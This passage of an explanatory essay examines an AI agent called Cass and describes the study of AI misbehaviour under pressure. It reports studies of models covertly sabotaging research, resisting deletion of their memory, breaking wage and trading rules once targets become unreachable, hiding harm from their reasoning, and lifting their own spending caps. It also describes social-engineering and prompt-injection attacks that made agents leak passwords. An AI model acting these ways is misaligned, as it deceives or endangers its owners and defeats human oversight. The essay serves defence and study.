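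Lynch and colleagues also deliberately explored scenarios until they found troubling behaviour, and they give no rate for this one. They ran each model 20 times in a different scenario, in which models could secretly sabotage a research project they objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's outputs also mentioned most often that it might be in a test. A threat that has no effect on one model could therefore lead another to copy files, and nobody has said which model Cass used.

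In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models sometimes also acted to keep other models from being shut down, which the researchers call "peer preservation". A preference for one's own survival wouldn't explain this. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating the way people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If either is right, self-preservation would be one example of a broader pattern that models have learned from human writing.

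The closest thing to a repeat of Cass's ultimatum is a pair of simulated runs in Chopra's *Asking agents to make money to survive*. Chopra told two agents to make money "by any means necessary". Each $100 they earned would buy them another million tokens, and they would die if they ran out. He used a second language model to invent the results of every web search, email and command, so the agents could do no real damage. He told one agent it had 10,000 tokens left and the other that it had a million.

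Neither agent earned anything, but the poorer one behaved better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if desperation breeds misconduct. The poorer agent kept reminding itself to stay within the law, gave up on plans beyond its budget, and ended with the line "I'd rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems". The richer agent invented a name, a date of birth, an American address and an education for a site that had asked for its real identity.

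Two runs are too few to show that having less money makes an agent behave more ethically. The richer agent had time to try many more things, so it came across more forms it could lie on. But the poorer agent's closing line is a good example of the difficulty with Cass, because it is a stirring line about death that reads like the last page of a novel.

### Did the threat get better work out of Cass?

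The threat did not increase sales. A flurry of activity follows it in Fry's video, which may well leave the impression that threats are the best way to get more out of an OpenClaw agent, as the poster on the Godot forum thought. But every email used tokens, and some recipients had to spend time on theirs.

Other agents have been as active with no reported threat of deletion. The seven in the Bottleneck Labs trial sent an average of about 400 emails each and attracted hardly any visitors. A time limit and an order to make money were apparently enough to prompt this outreach, which was no more effective than Cass's.

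Gaskell, an agent that ran on the same software as Cass at about the same time, got credit for a result that depended on other people, with no sign that anyone had threatened it. OpenClaw Manchester (2026) advertises a free meetup at a city-centre hotel on 1 April 2026, with a keynote speaker and an evening's agenda, "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell, an OpenClaw agent". Like selling a mug, this task depended on getting strangers interested. The event page doesn't mention a threat, but an invitation probably wouldn't. The page is also publicity, and doesn't describe how much people helped.

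A threat could plausibly help an agent that would otherwise stop too soon. Most of Bottleneck Labs' agents chose to sleep for much of their time, and an ultimatum might have kept them awake. But a threat can't supply an audience, a better product or a way past a shop's defences. A threat made in the evening could also lose its effect by morning unless the software kept repeating it to the model. When Anthropic replayed the session in which its model attacked PyPI, a reminder of the rules lost more than half its effect within three steps.

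In Chopra's runs, pressure changed the agent's methods more than its results. The agent with few tokens combined several actions into one step to save money, and rejected anything that looked too long. That would have improved Cass's search for paperclips. But the agent's behavior came from being told what resources it had left, which an owner can do without mentioning death.

### Pressure to make money and worse conduct

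Cass's conduct under pressure was mild. It sent unsolicited messages, but in its email to the editor it was honest about who was writing and why. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that Cass might have behaved worse if it could not have met the target honestly.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) isolates the effect of a target most cleanly, because its paired runs differ only in whether the target keeps getting harder. In one scenario, the agent set wages, and by the final phase its cost target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Three of the eight models, including GPT-5.4, kept to the legal minimum in every run. The other five paid less in some or all runs, from 46.7% of runs for o3-mini to 100% for Qwen3-Max. In the matched runs, where the target never fell below the legal minimum, every model stayed within the law.

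In the second scenario, which involved trading, violations again appeared only once the agents could no longer meet the target with a permitted trade. Seven of the eight models then went from full compliance to breaking the rule 90–100% of the time within a single phase. An owner who tested such an agent with a demanding but achievable target would see no violations, and so wouldn't learn that it would break the rule once the target was out of reach. Cass's target was achievable, at least in principle, since one honest sale would have met it.

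An explicit threat to an agent's survival has a measurable effect too. *MemeEconomy* (2026) has agents choose memes to publish, and compares their choices with and without economic pressure on their survival. All ten models chose the most harmful type of meme more often under pressure, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. They mostly interpreted the event and the audience correctly in both conditions, so confusion alone doesn't explain the change. The paper attributes it to models predicting that edgy content will be profitable and taking more risks under pressure. The leading models were also much less likely to mention the harm in their reasoning when they were under pressure, which makes reading an agent's notes a less reliable way to supervise it.

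*Survive at All Costs* (2026) puts four models in charge of a company's financial reports and warns them that consecutive losses will lead to their dismissal. All four reported correctly in the two profitable years. The paper finds that under the pressure of losses, models could take malicious actions to keep their position. But even without a threat, a model might soften bad news to suit a board's likely preference for good news, so comparing profitable and loss-making years can't isolate the effect of the threat.

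Not every study finds an effect. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether trading agents sent more misleading messages when their revenue was falling. For agents in decline, the odds of a misleading message were 0.85 times as high when compared over three days and 1.39 times as high over two days. The uncertainty is wide, and the three-day result is compatible with anything from about a quarter of the odds to almost two and a half times the odds. Falling revenue is also less direct pressure than a message that mentions deletion, and an agent may not notice it unless it checks.

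AI agents can misbehave without being threatened. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a Harvard Business School study in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. Told only to maximise profit, they showed a "broad pattern" of misconduct that included lying and collusion.

Other agents can also stop misconduct or make it possible. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee trade in which six agents ran farms, roasters and shops for 90 days. When the researchers gave both roasters a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices, so both could record sales without doing real business. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, while other rivals often accepted. Cass had no rival to conspire with and dealt only with strangers,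 who could ignore it.

The studies suggest that pressure does most harm when an agent can relieve it by breaking a rule and has no honest way to relieve it. The deadline for selling one mug met neither condition very well. Managers see the same problem with pressure when they set sales targets for staff.

### The comparison nobody ran

A proper test would run many copies of Cass with the same model, memory files, shop and 9 a.m. deadline, and threaten only some of them with deletion. The researchers should decide beforehand what to count for each one, such as strangers contacted, false statements, attempts to copy its memory, purchases from its own shop, and sales.

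The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that an unthreatened agent writes to a journalist in a proportion *p*₁ of runs and a threatened one in a proportion *p*₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs roughly this many runs:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the threat raised the proportion from 30% to 70%, about 21 runs in each group would be enough. If the threat raised it only to 45%, a change about as large as the average effect in *MemeEconomy*, each group would need about 160 runs. At the illustrative prices for a 200-step run in the paperclip example, the 320 runs in both groups would cost about $41,000, or about $4,500 with caching. A university department could afford $4,500, and a large AI company could afford either amount.

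Comparing two groups would show whether the threat mattered, but not why. To learn why, the researchers would also have to vary its terms, for example by telling the agent that it would be deleted whatever happened, or that another agent would take over the shop. Lynch and colleagues did something similar by changing a single sentence in a prompt that asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused in all 18 transcripts, so the right answer was always no. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74.4% of the time when the prompt warned that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, but only 3.3% of the time when the prompt attached that consequence to a "yes". The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

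Repeating Cass's night is harder because its emails went to real people. Even at 20 messages a run, 320 runs would send 6,400 pitches for a joke mug, many to the same few technology editors. The researchers would need to simulate the recipients, and agents tend to notice when they are in a simulation. Both of Chopra's agents decided within a few turns that their world was probably simulated. When he added a sentence to the prompt insisting that the world was real, the next agent became more suspicious and cited the threat of death as one reason.

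That could spoil the comparison. If threats make a model more likely to suspect a test, the two groups would differ in suspicion as well as in whether they were threatened, and a model that believes nothing is real may behave better or worse for that reason alone. One remedy would be to use a working shop and recruit a few dozen people to receive its emails, without telling them which agents were under threat. The agents would then be writing to real people, who could reply as they pleased or buy a mug.

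## George: how Cass was talked into leaking its passwords

In one other episode, Cass's builders told it that it would lose its memory, and this time it gave away its passwords. According to Human Resources Director, the team introduced a software engineer called George in their WhatsApp group and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George was Fry, writing from a different phone number. He claimed that Cass was about to lose its memory and could get it back only by disclosing everything. A second engineer on the project says Cass handed over its API keys, usernames and passwords, then posted them on a public website. Claw Times, a niche news site, quotes the same engineer saying that Cass also leaked them in the WhatsApp group.

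The website made the leak much worse because anyone could copy the secrets from a public page, while in the group they had reached only one outsider, whom the team had warned Cass about. An API key works for whoever has it until its owner cancels it. Taking the page down would not show who had already read it, so the only safe response was to replace every key and password. Nobody has reported that anything was stolen or that George asked Cass to publish anything.

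Human Resources Director writes that this moment "involved no deadline at all". George's story had no 9 a.m. cutoff, but it was still urgent because the wipe was supposedly imminent. The bigger difference was that Cass now had to break an order from its owners to keep its memory, whereas in the mug shop it had to make a sale, which they wanted anyway.

George's story was also unconvincing. In OpenClaw, an agent's memory is normally a folder of text files, which anyone can back up by copying. Typing passwords into a chat would not restore it. Cass could have checked whether the files were still there, or asked Maginnis, who was in the same group. None of the accounts mentions Cass doing either.

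The video shows little of the conversation. *A Postscript about Claude Mythos* places the story of Summer Yue's inbox at 16:40 and the leak at 18:14, so the video spends at most a minute and a half on George. Nobody has said how many messages he sent, whether he tried other stories first, or how long before the leak the team had given its order. The timing of the order matters because the software may have dropped it when shortening a long history, as apparently happened with Yue's instruction to wait.

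### What might have persuaded Cass

The threat to Cass's memory is the obvious explanation for the leak, since a copy on a public website would survive a wipe. But passwords are an odd thing to save, because their owners could reset them.

George's apparent expertise may have mattered as much. The team had introduced him as a software engineer, and an engineer would plausibly know about a failing memory. The owners' introduction also gave him some standing, although their order should have removed most of it.

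Cass may also have been trying to help. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) concludes that both the models and the software around them emphasise "fulfilling the user request" and are bad at recognising when an instruction is one stage of an attack. Cass may even have thought that doing what George asked would help its owners. Fry and Maginnis would have lost their agent's notes in a wipe, and Cass, out of loyalty, might have decided that breaking the order would do them less harm.

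Researchers could separate these causes by changing one part of the story at a time. In one version, George could be a florist. In another, he could say that the team was about to lose its photographs, with no risk to Cass, and in a third he could ask for the passwords without giving a reason. Fry had only one conversation with one agent, which isn't enough to separate the causes. However, a study from earlier in 2026 shows that an agent can leak secrets without any threat to its memory.

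### Other OpenClaw agents and strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe the closest thing to a larger version of the George test. In February 2026 they ran six agents on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, with email, a lasting memory and unrestricted use of the command line. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Owners and outsiders talked to the agents by email and on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

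An agent called Jarvis came closest to Cass's position. It managed a fictional owner's mailbox, where the researchers had planted a bank account number, a US Social Security number and medical details. A researcher who was not the owner got Jarvis to disclose these details without threatening it, by inventing a plausible project with an approaching deadline. Jarvis refused his direct request for the Social Security number, but sent him everything when he asked for the whole email.

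Another agent, Ash, gave an outsider a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine, none of which had anything to do with him. He had first accused Ash of breaching someone's privacy, and Ash had apologised. He then said time was running out and made a precise technical request. Guilt, urgency and his apparent competence all encouraged Ash to comply, so this case, like Cass's, involved several kinds of pressure at once.

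Two conversations with Ash give some indication of how much a threat to an agent's memory counts. In one, a researcher complained, correctly, that Ash had named people in a public post without their consent, and rejected each apology as too small. Ash deleted the names from its memory and agreed to leave the server, but refused to delete the whole memory file because it would then "cease existing as a coherent agent". In the other, a researcher adopted the display name of Ash's owner and opened a new private channel. Ash accepted the false identity and deleted all its memory files when asked. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that apparent authority can outweigh whatever importance a model attaches to its memory.

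The agents also resisted many attacks. Jarvis, which had already disclosed the bank account number, refused to alter it in the stored email. One researcher tried more than 14 versions of a message with fake signs of system authority, and the agent rejected them all. The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, turned away a man who claimed by email to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. Mira called his message "classic social engineering". The agents then confirmed their judgement by asking the owner's Discord account, but the man had said that account was among those stolen, so the impostor would have answered if his story had been true.

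A model can therefore name a trick and still fall for a different version of it. Doug and Mira had also run commands for a researcher who wasn't their owner. When she asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused but Mira complied, and Doug later warned Mira that the request was social engineering. Cass's model had very probably learned about phishing from its training text too, so it probably didn't leak the passwords out of ignorance.

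Like Fry's video, the study by Shapira and colleagues shows what can happen. The researchers weren't trying to measure how often agents fail. Participants chose what to try, and not every unsuccessful attempt was recorded. The study is better evidence than the video because it covers more agents, names their models, reports cases where the agent resisted, and comes with a full log of the Discord conversations.

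They attribute many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a stable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. Without one, agents tend to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively", and George probably fit all three descriptions.

### Why the order was weak protection

The team's order not to tell George anything sensitive was a sentence in a chat, and the names beside the messages were also text. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which analyses OpenClaw's code as it stood in February, confirms that the software sends the model the chat history with each new message. The model would therefore have received George's claim in the same context as the team's order, if the order was still there.

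The model then responds to all of it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that language models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from. Developers train them to give more weight to an owner's instructions, which makes them more likely to obey the owner but doesn't guarantee it. A long, urgent and specific message from George could still outweigh a short order from earlier in the chat.

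Ordinary software can enforce the same rule much more firmly. A program could compare the sender's number with a list of the owners' numbers and refuse to release a password to anyone else. George's claims about Cass's memory wouldn't change its answer, because it wouldn't process his story. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related recommendation that security teams verify whom an agent is acting for. Cass didn't need to discover that George was Fry in disguise, because the order was about George and Cass had already identified the sender as George.

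This weakness is closely related to prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in an outsider's text that it was only supposed to process. Krebs on Security calls prompt injection "machines social engineering other machines", but the two are worth distinguishing, because its own example involves no conversation. Cline, an AI coding assistant, used a language model to sort problem reports filed on GitHub. In January 2026 an attacker filed a report with an instruction in its title, and the model followed the instruction instead of treating it as text to sort. With the help of several other security flaws, the attacker got OpenClaw installed on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

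George mainly used social engineering. Cass was supposed to read his messages as part of a conversation, and he got the passwords by lying to it. Solving prompt injection would still leave agents, like people, vulnerable to a good liar. A future model that could perfectly separate instructions from the material it reads would ignore the instructions in the title of the report sent to Cline. It would also understand that George had no right to give it orders, but it might still believe him about the memory wipe and decide for itself that disclosing the passwords was the best response.

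An agent can guard against a lie by checking it with someone else, as Cass could have done with Maginnis, but checking doesn't help if the model has already obeyed an instruction. Limiting what the agent can give away helps in both cases.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison called three capabilities that together let an outsider steal data through an agent the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider can control, and a way to send data out. The attacker needs no password or software flaw, only a text that the agent will read. Willison lists many products in which researchers found the problem, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. The companies usually fixed it by blocking the way data was sent out. An owner who combines tools from different sources, as Cass's builders did, has no company to do this for them.

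Maginnis applied the idea to Cass in the video. Human Resources Director lists his three ingredients as access to private data, access to the internet, and exposure to instructions from people the agent shouldn't trust. This wording is slightly less exact than Willison's, because the internet can both bring in untrusted text and let data out. Cass's WhatsApp group also did both, since George's story came in through it and the passwords went out through it. Cutting Cass off from the rest of the internet would have kept the passwords off the public website, but George would still have received them.

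| Part of the trifecta | Where Cass had it | What removing it would have prevented | What removing it would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Keys, passwords and earlier conversations | George would have found little worth stealing | No logins or card, so no shop and no purchases |
| Untrusted content | George's messages, incoming email, web pages | George's claim would never have reached the model | No web searches, and no replies from customers or journalists |
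| A way to send data out | The group chat, email, social media, the web | Cass could have believed George but told him nothing | No pothole complaint, no publicity and no shop |

Removing any one part of the lethal trifecta would have stopped the leak, but removing it completely would also have ended most of the experiment. In *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, Bowley thinks that people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta limits what agents can be used for. Cass's tasks support this view. To buy paperclips from an unfamiliar shop, for example, an agent has to use a card, read a web page written by a stranger, and send that stranger an order.

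A less drastic fix would be to keep the passwords in separate software that logs in to each account when needed. The model could then use the accounts without receiving the passwords as text, so Cass could not have recited them to George. He could still have asked it to forward an inbox, so this would limit the damage but not make it safe to let strangers message Cass. Leaving George out of the group would have had no downside, but another stranger could still have reached Cass by email.

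Another option is a filter that looks for malicious messages. Willison is deeply suspicious of these products. Their makers may claim to catch 95% of attacks, but he considers that a failing grade in web security, because there are endless ways to phrase an attack and the attacker can keep trying. George's message might have been difficult to filter, because many honest conversations with engineers also include warnings about lost data and requests for login details.

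### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

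If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. A session here means one continuous context. The third property is broader than Willison's because it covers any change the agent makes. It would include a stranger persuading an agent to delete a shop, even if no data leaves.

The rule would have let Cass send the pothole complaint without approval, because looking up an address on the web and sending an email from an account with nothing private in it involves only [A] and [C]. Buying the paperclips involves all three, so Fry would have had to approve the order. She or Maginnis would also have had to approve each reply in the WhatsApp group, because George was present and Cass had access to the passwords. A list of passwords in a draft message is easy to spot, so approval would very probably have prevented this leak.

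The mug shop is harder to protect, even if its work is split between sessions, because OpenClaw's memory files carry text from one session to the next. One session could read customers' messages without access to the shop's accounts, while another managed the accounts and read nothing directly from strangers. If a stranger gets the first session to save something harmful, the second will still read it as part of the agent's own notes.

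*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested how easily an attack could make a lasting change of this sort. It covered three of OpenClaw's files, including the agent's memory and its notes on the owner, with 30 cases per file for each of four models. The attacks succeeded in 53% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the file. When the same models ran in another agent program, the attacks succeeded in only 7% to 27% of cases. The difference must come largely from the software, so the result is relevant to Cass even though nobody has identified its model. The safer program often completed fewer of the legitimate tasks, so it may be safer partly because it is less useful.

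*Agents of Chaos* includes a real example. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules. Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

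One criticism of the rule is that it gives the impression that any two properties are harmless. Another, from the security company Evoke Security (2025), is that it can limit what an agent does. Evoke also objects that asking for human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". People get used to clicking "yes". Meta accepts part of this, and gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning to show that a design can follow the rule and still fail.

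According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram that accompanied the rule labelled every overlap of two properties "Safe", which is too generous. When a researcher posing as Ash's owner invented a dangerous man and asked Ash to warn everyone about him, Ash emailed the accusation to its full mailing list. The harm came from what Ash sent, and the researcher didn't need any of the owner's secrets. Meta is more careful in its own text, where it warns that the rule doesn't deal with spam or an agent's mistakes, and that the rule supplements least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task needs.

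The objections are good reasons to stay careful even when an agent has only two of the three properties. They don't show that it is any safer to run an agent with all three and nobody checking it, which was Cass's situation.

### When an agent can approve its own actions

Human approval also fails if the agent can supply it. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-HITL* at Cornell Tech and Yale, using ten small and medium-sized models released between April and July 2026. In one setting, the agent had a digital wallet with a $10 spending cap. Raising the cap required a code that the wallet company emailed to the owner. The agent could read the code because its job was to summarise the owner's email. The researchers planted hostile messages in the inbox and ran each model 50 times.

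The paper reports that seven of the ten models lifted the cap in at least one run. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) gives nine, citing a social media post from the research initiative behind the study. Seven models also leaked protected credentials in a programming task, and five reset the password of the owner's shopping account. Qwen and DeepSeek models were the most vulnerable. Among the GPT and Gemini models, the more advanced ones generally resisted better. No attack succeeded against a Claude model, though 50 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

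The study also tests the kind of protection Cass had. The researchers told every agent to act only on the user's own message, never on text returned by a tool, and to stop and ask if a request conflicted with its limits. Most of the models broke this instruction at least once, even though it is clearer and more general than "don't share anything sensitive with George". The researchers used the same messages against every model, so an attacker who tailored them to one model might succeed more often.

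To avoid moving real money repeatedly, they stopped most of the runs once the agent had removed the cap. They let one run finish, and an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro sent $1,000 to the address the attacker had specified. After they reported the problem, the wallet company updated its documentation to warn against giving such agents access to email.

Breckenridge and colleagues also prove that this problem extends beyond one company. In their model, a person communicates with a service only through a computer that the agent may control, so the service can't reliably distinguish the person's approval from the agent's. No protocol can guarantee human approval under those conditions. A guarantee requires something trustworthy outside the agent's control, such as a separate device with a button that only a person can press, and the device must meet further requirements. The researchers built a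 working version with ordinary phones and a hardware wallet.

An approval code sent to an inbox the agent reads would give an owner like Fry almost no extra protection. Requiring her fingerprint on a phone the agent can't control would add a lot, as long as the phone shows what she is approving.

### Whether newer models are harder to fool

Resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports figures from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. None of 200 attacks succeeded in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, as Cass did, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Given 200 attempts, an attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with the safeguards.

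If the attempts were independent, a 17.8% chance of success each time would give the attacker more than a 78.6% chance of succeeding by the eighth attempt. Reaching that rate actually took far more attempts, presumably because some kinds of attack almost never work while others work quickly. This is somewhat reassuring for an owner, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time with the safeguards on.

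The laboratories have reported progress since then. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection test from an outside security company, Gray Swan. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress has been less even against indirect attacks, which reach the model through a document or web page instead of the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concludes that GPT-5.6 resists direct attacks better, but that, given its results on indirect ones, an agent's security still depends on the permissions and controls around it.

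These tests mostly measure whether a model obeys hidden or hostile instructions, whereas George told a lie. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a November study, is a closer comparison because its agents had to pay for things while some sellers tried to cheat them. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks involving dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna, from the same family, passed two. When sellers asked to be paid again for data the agent had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

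The best models of late 2026 might therefore resist George's deception, but the company that made a model is a poor predictor of whether it would. OpenClaw lets an owner switch models while keeping the same passwords, accounts and group chat. An owner who tested an agent with a fake George would have to repeat the test after changing its model.

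## Is an AI agent an insider? What the case means for employers

Fry and Maginnis chose to run Cass and accepted the risk themselves. An employer may not get that choice, because an employee can install OpenClaw for free and connect it to a work inbox without telling anyone. Stephen Owens argues in Human Resources Director that Cass's behaviour "maps closely onto problems the profession already manages in people". He names three: targets that distort judgement, staff who exceed their authority, and colleagues whom an outsider can talk into handing over secrets.

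Security specialists call the general problem insider risk, the risk of harm from anyone or anything an organisation has trusted with access. If Owens is right, a personnel department already knows much of what it needs to know about AI agents. But if the resemblance is superficial, the department may try remedies such as training and discipline, which have little effect on software.

### Three comparisons with staff

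Owens compares the mug shop to a sales floor, where a severe penalty for missing a hard target often leads to frantic activity and unapproved outreach. He adds that an agent does this at machine speed and can send the messages under someone else's name. Cass did send a lot of messages after the threat. But its builders had demanded a sale by morning, and nobody has reported that they limited how it could get one, so it is hard to say which messages they would have refused. Cass also told the technology editor that it was an AI. Owens's warning combines these sales messages with the one Cass sent under someone else's name, the letter to the MP, which came from a largely unrelated episode with no sales target and no reported threat.

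His claim about targets in general is better supported, since some studies of agents under pressure found more rule-breaking once a target was out of reach. An employer can respond much as it would with staff, by setting targets that can be met honestly and ruling out the worst ways of meeting them. But an agent with an impossible target will often keep trying, where a salesperson might complain to a manager or look for another job, so the agent's owner has to notice that the target is unreasonable.

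The letter to the MP fits the comparison with a new employee better. Cass did the job it was given and then did another in its owner's name, as an overkeen junior might. Owens describes Cass as a new hire with a bank card and "no manager", and the lack of a manager probably explains much of what happened. Someone would normally tell a new hire who they can write to and what they can sign. Many companies already have written rules like these, which would suit an agent well because they are specific.

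An agent is harder to correct than a junior employee. A junior who gets into trouble over one letter will probably take more care with the next, and with invoices and press releases too. With Cass, someone would have had to add a new rule to its files and word it broadly enough to cover situations nobody had thought of.

The leak to George is the closest match. Owens calls it a "classic social engineering playbook with a new target", and he expects people who try to manipulate a company's staff to turn to the agents those staff have set up. George invented an emergency, sounded as if he knew about computers, and asked for the passwords as part of the repair. Plenty of employees have fallen for something similar, but one whose manager had just said not to tell George anything sensitive would have been more suspicious, and very few would have gone on to publish the passwords.

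Phishing training has no direct equivalent for an agent. The owner can add a warning to the agent's instructions, but the team had already warned Cass about George. Letting the agent use accounts without receiving the passwords would protect them much better.

The New Zealand edition of Human Resources Director describes agents that employees have "quietly" set up. Cass was set up openly, so the experiment is not evidence about hidden agents, although these may be the bigger problem for employers.

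### A theory of AI insiders

A year before Owens's article, Martin and Mercer (2025) made a fuller version of the comparison in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*. They try to work out which methods of managing untrustworthy people would also work on AI. Paul Martin used to run the UK government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define a human insider as any person who breaks an organisation's trust by acting in ways that could do harm, and say the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

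The UK's authority for personnel security uses a different definition. According to *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), an earlier version of the article, the authority has since 2023 counted as an insider anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. If that definition also covered software, Cass would have been an insider from the day it got its email account. Under Martin and Mercer's own definition, it became one only when it misused its access, which it had certainly done by the time of the leak. The official definition is more practical for an employer, which can list the agents that have access today but may not learn of misuse until after it happens.

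Martin and Mercer compare insiders by how deliberately they act, how far an outsider directs them, how well they hide what they do, when they turn harmful, and how much access they have. Cass is an unusual insider by these measures. The most damaging human insiders work in secret for a capable outsider, while Cass leaked passwords in a group chat that its owners could read and then on a public website. Most known human insiders also turn harmful after they join. Cass was probably susceptible to a good story before it had any job, because of its language model, so a check beforehand might have found this weakness.

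The table lists some of the usual measures for staff, the equivalents Martin and Mercer suggest, and a judgement on whether each would have helped with Cass.

| Measure for staff | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Value in Cass's case |
|---|---|---|
| CV and work history | The developer's published description of the model and its test results | Some, as a guide to choosing a model |
| Criminal record check | None yet, though a public body could keep records of misconduct by AI systems | None |
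| Psychological assessment | Tests of honesty and of resistance to manipulation | High, if the tests had included someone like George |
| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | Similar monitoring, adapted to agents | Might have caught the leak early, but not prevented it |
| Colleagues who report concerns | Other models that check the agent's output | Possibly high, if the check came before each message |
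| Deterrence | Persuading outsiders that attempts to manipulate the agent will fail | Little, since George was part of the experiment |

Agents are easier to test than people. No employer can try the same trick on a job applicant a thousand times, but Martin and Mercer point out that models can be tested endlessly and that automated tests run very quickly. If an agent leaked nothing in 1,000 independent conversations with a simulated George, its owner could be about 95% confident that it would fall for that story less than 0.3% of the time, though a different story might still work on the first attempt.

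Intentions are the hardest criterion to apply to AI. Martin and Mercer judge trustworthiness in people by good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency, and they think the last three translate reasonably well to AI. Their position on intentions seems to have shifted. In January 2025, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, their short commentary for RUSI, described some models as already capable of scheming. By October they were writing that misleading behaviour in language models does not signify scheming, because the models lack human-like consciousness. That reason is not wholly convincing, since a model could hide its actions to reach a goal whether or not it was conscious, and an employer would need to detect the hiding in either case.

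They also acknowledge that little evidence supports many of the methods organisations use on people. A few of these methods may not work very well on staff, and some may work no better on agents.

### The case against calling it an insider

Unlike an employee, Cass had no contract, wage or reputation to lose. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a language model acted on an insider tip about a share, despite having information that the company disapproved of such trading, and then hid the reason from its manager. They comment that most people would see the sense in doing what the management says, and their earlier version adds that people want to keep their jobs. Cass's builders gave it something like a job to lose when they threatened to delete it. But George then used a similar threat to get the passwords, so an agent that responds to such threats may be less secure, even if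 it sells more.

Dismissal makes little sense either. If a company deletes a misbehaving agent and starts another with the same model and instructions, the replacement is effectively the same agent. But a company that finds a good fix can apply it to every copy at once.

Copying an agent also changes the pattern of risk. Suppose each of 100 employees has a 5% chance of falling for a particular trick, independently of the others. At least one of them is over 99% likely to fall for it, but the company would expect to lose only about five passwords. Now suppose 100 copies of one agent always respond identically, and the trick has a 5% chance of working on that model. The company will probably lose nothing, but it has a 5% chance of losing all 100 passwords. Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because the same model can give different answers, but a company with many copies of one agent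 should still worry more about a single trick that works on all of them.

Employers may do better to treat a misbehaving agent as faulty software or a hijacked account. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes AI systems as fundamentally IT systems. It advises organisations to manage them within their existing cyber security arrangements, and warns that rules designed for people do not always work well for agents.

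The guidance also describes the "confused deputy" problem, which closely fits the leak. A confused deputy is a program with extensive access that someone with less access manipulates into acting for them. George could not log in to Cass's accounts, but Cass could, and it gave him what he needed. This explanation doesn't involve loyalty, only the program's access and who can make requests of it, both of which an owner can change.

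Other episodes look even less like the work of an insider. The paperclip bill came from a loop that had no instruction to stop, and programs that keep running and use up resources are an old engineering problem. An employee who spent $100 trying to save 50p would be considered foolish, but not a security threat.

Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. If a company lets its whole sales team open the payroll files, an agent running under any salesperson's login can open them too, and can read them all in minutes. The company should have fixed those permissions before anyone installed an agent.

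Calling an agent an insider may also encourage managers to blame it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says, in a May 2026 blog post that New Business republished, that people remain accountable for deploying an agent, the access they gave it, its safeguards and what happens as a result. By that standard, whoever gave Cass a bank card is accountable for that decision.

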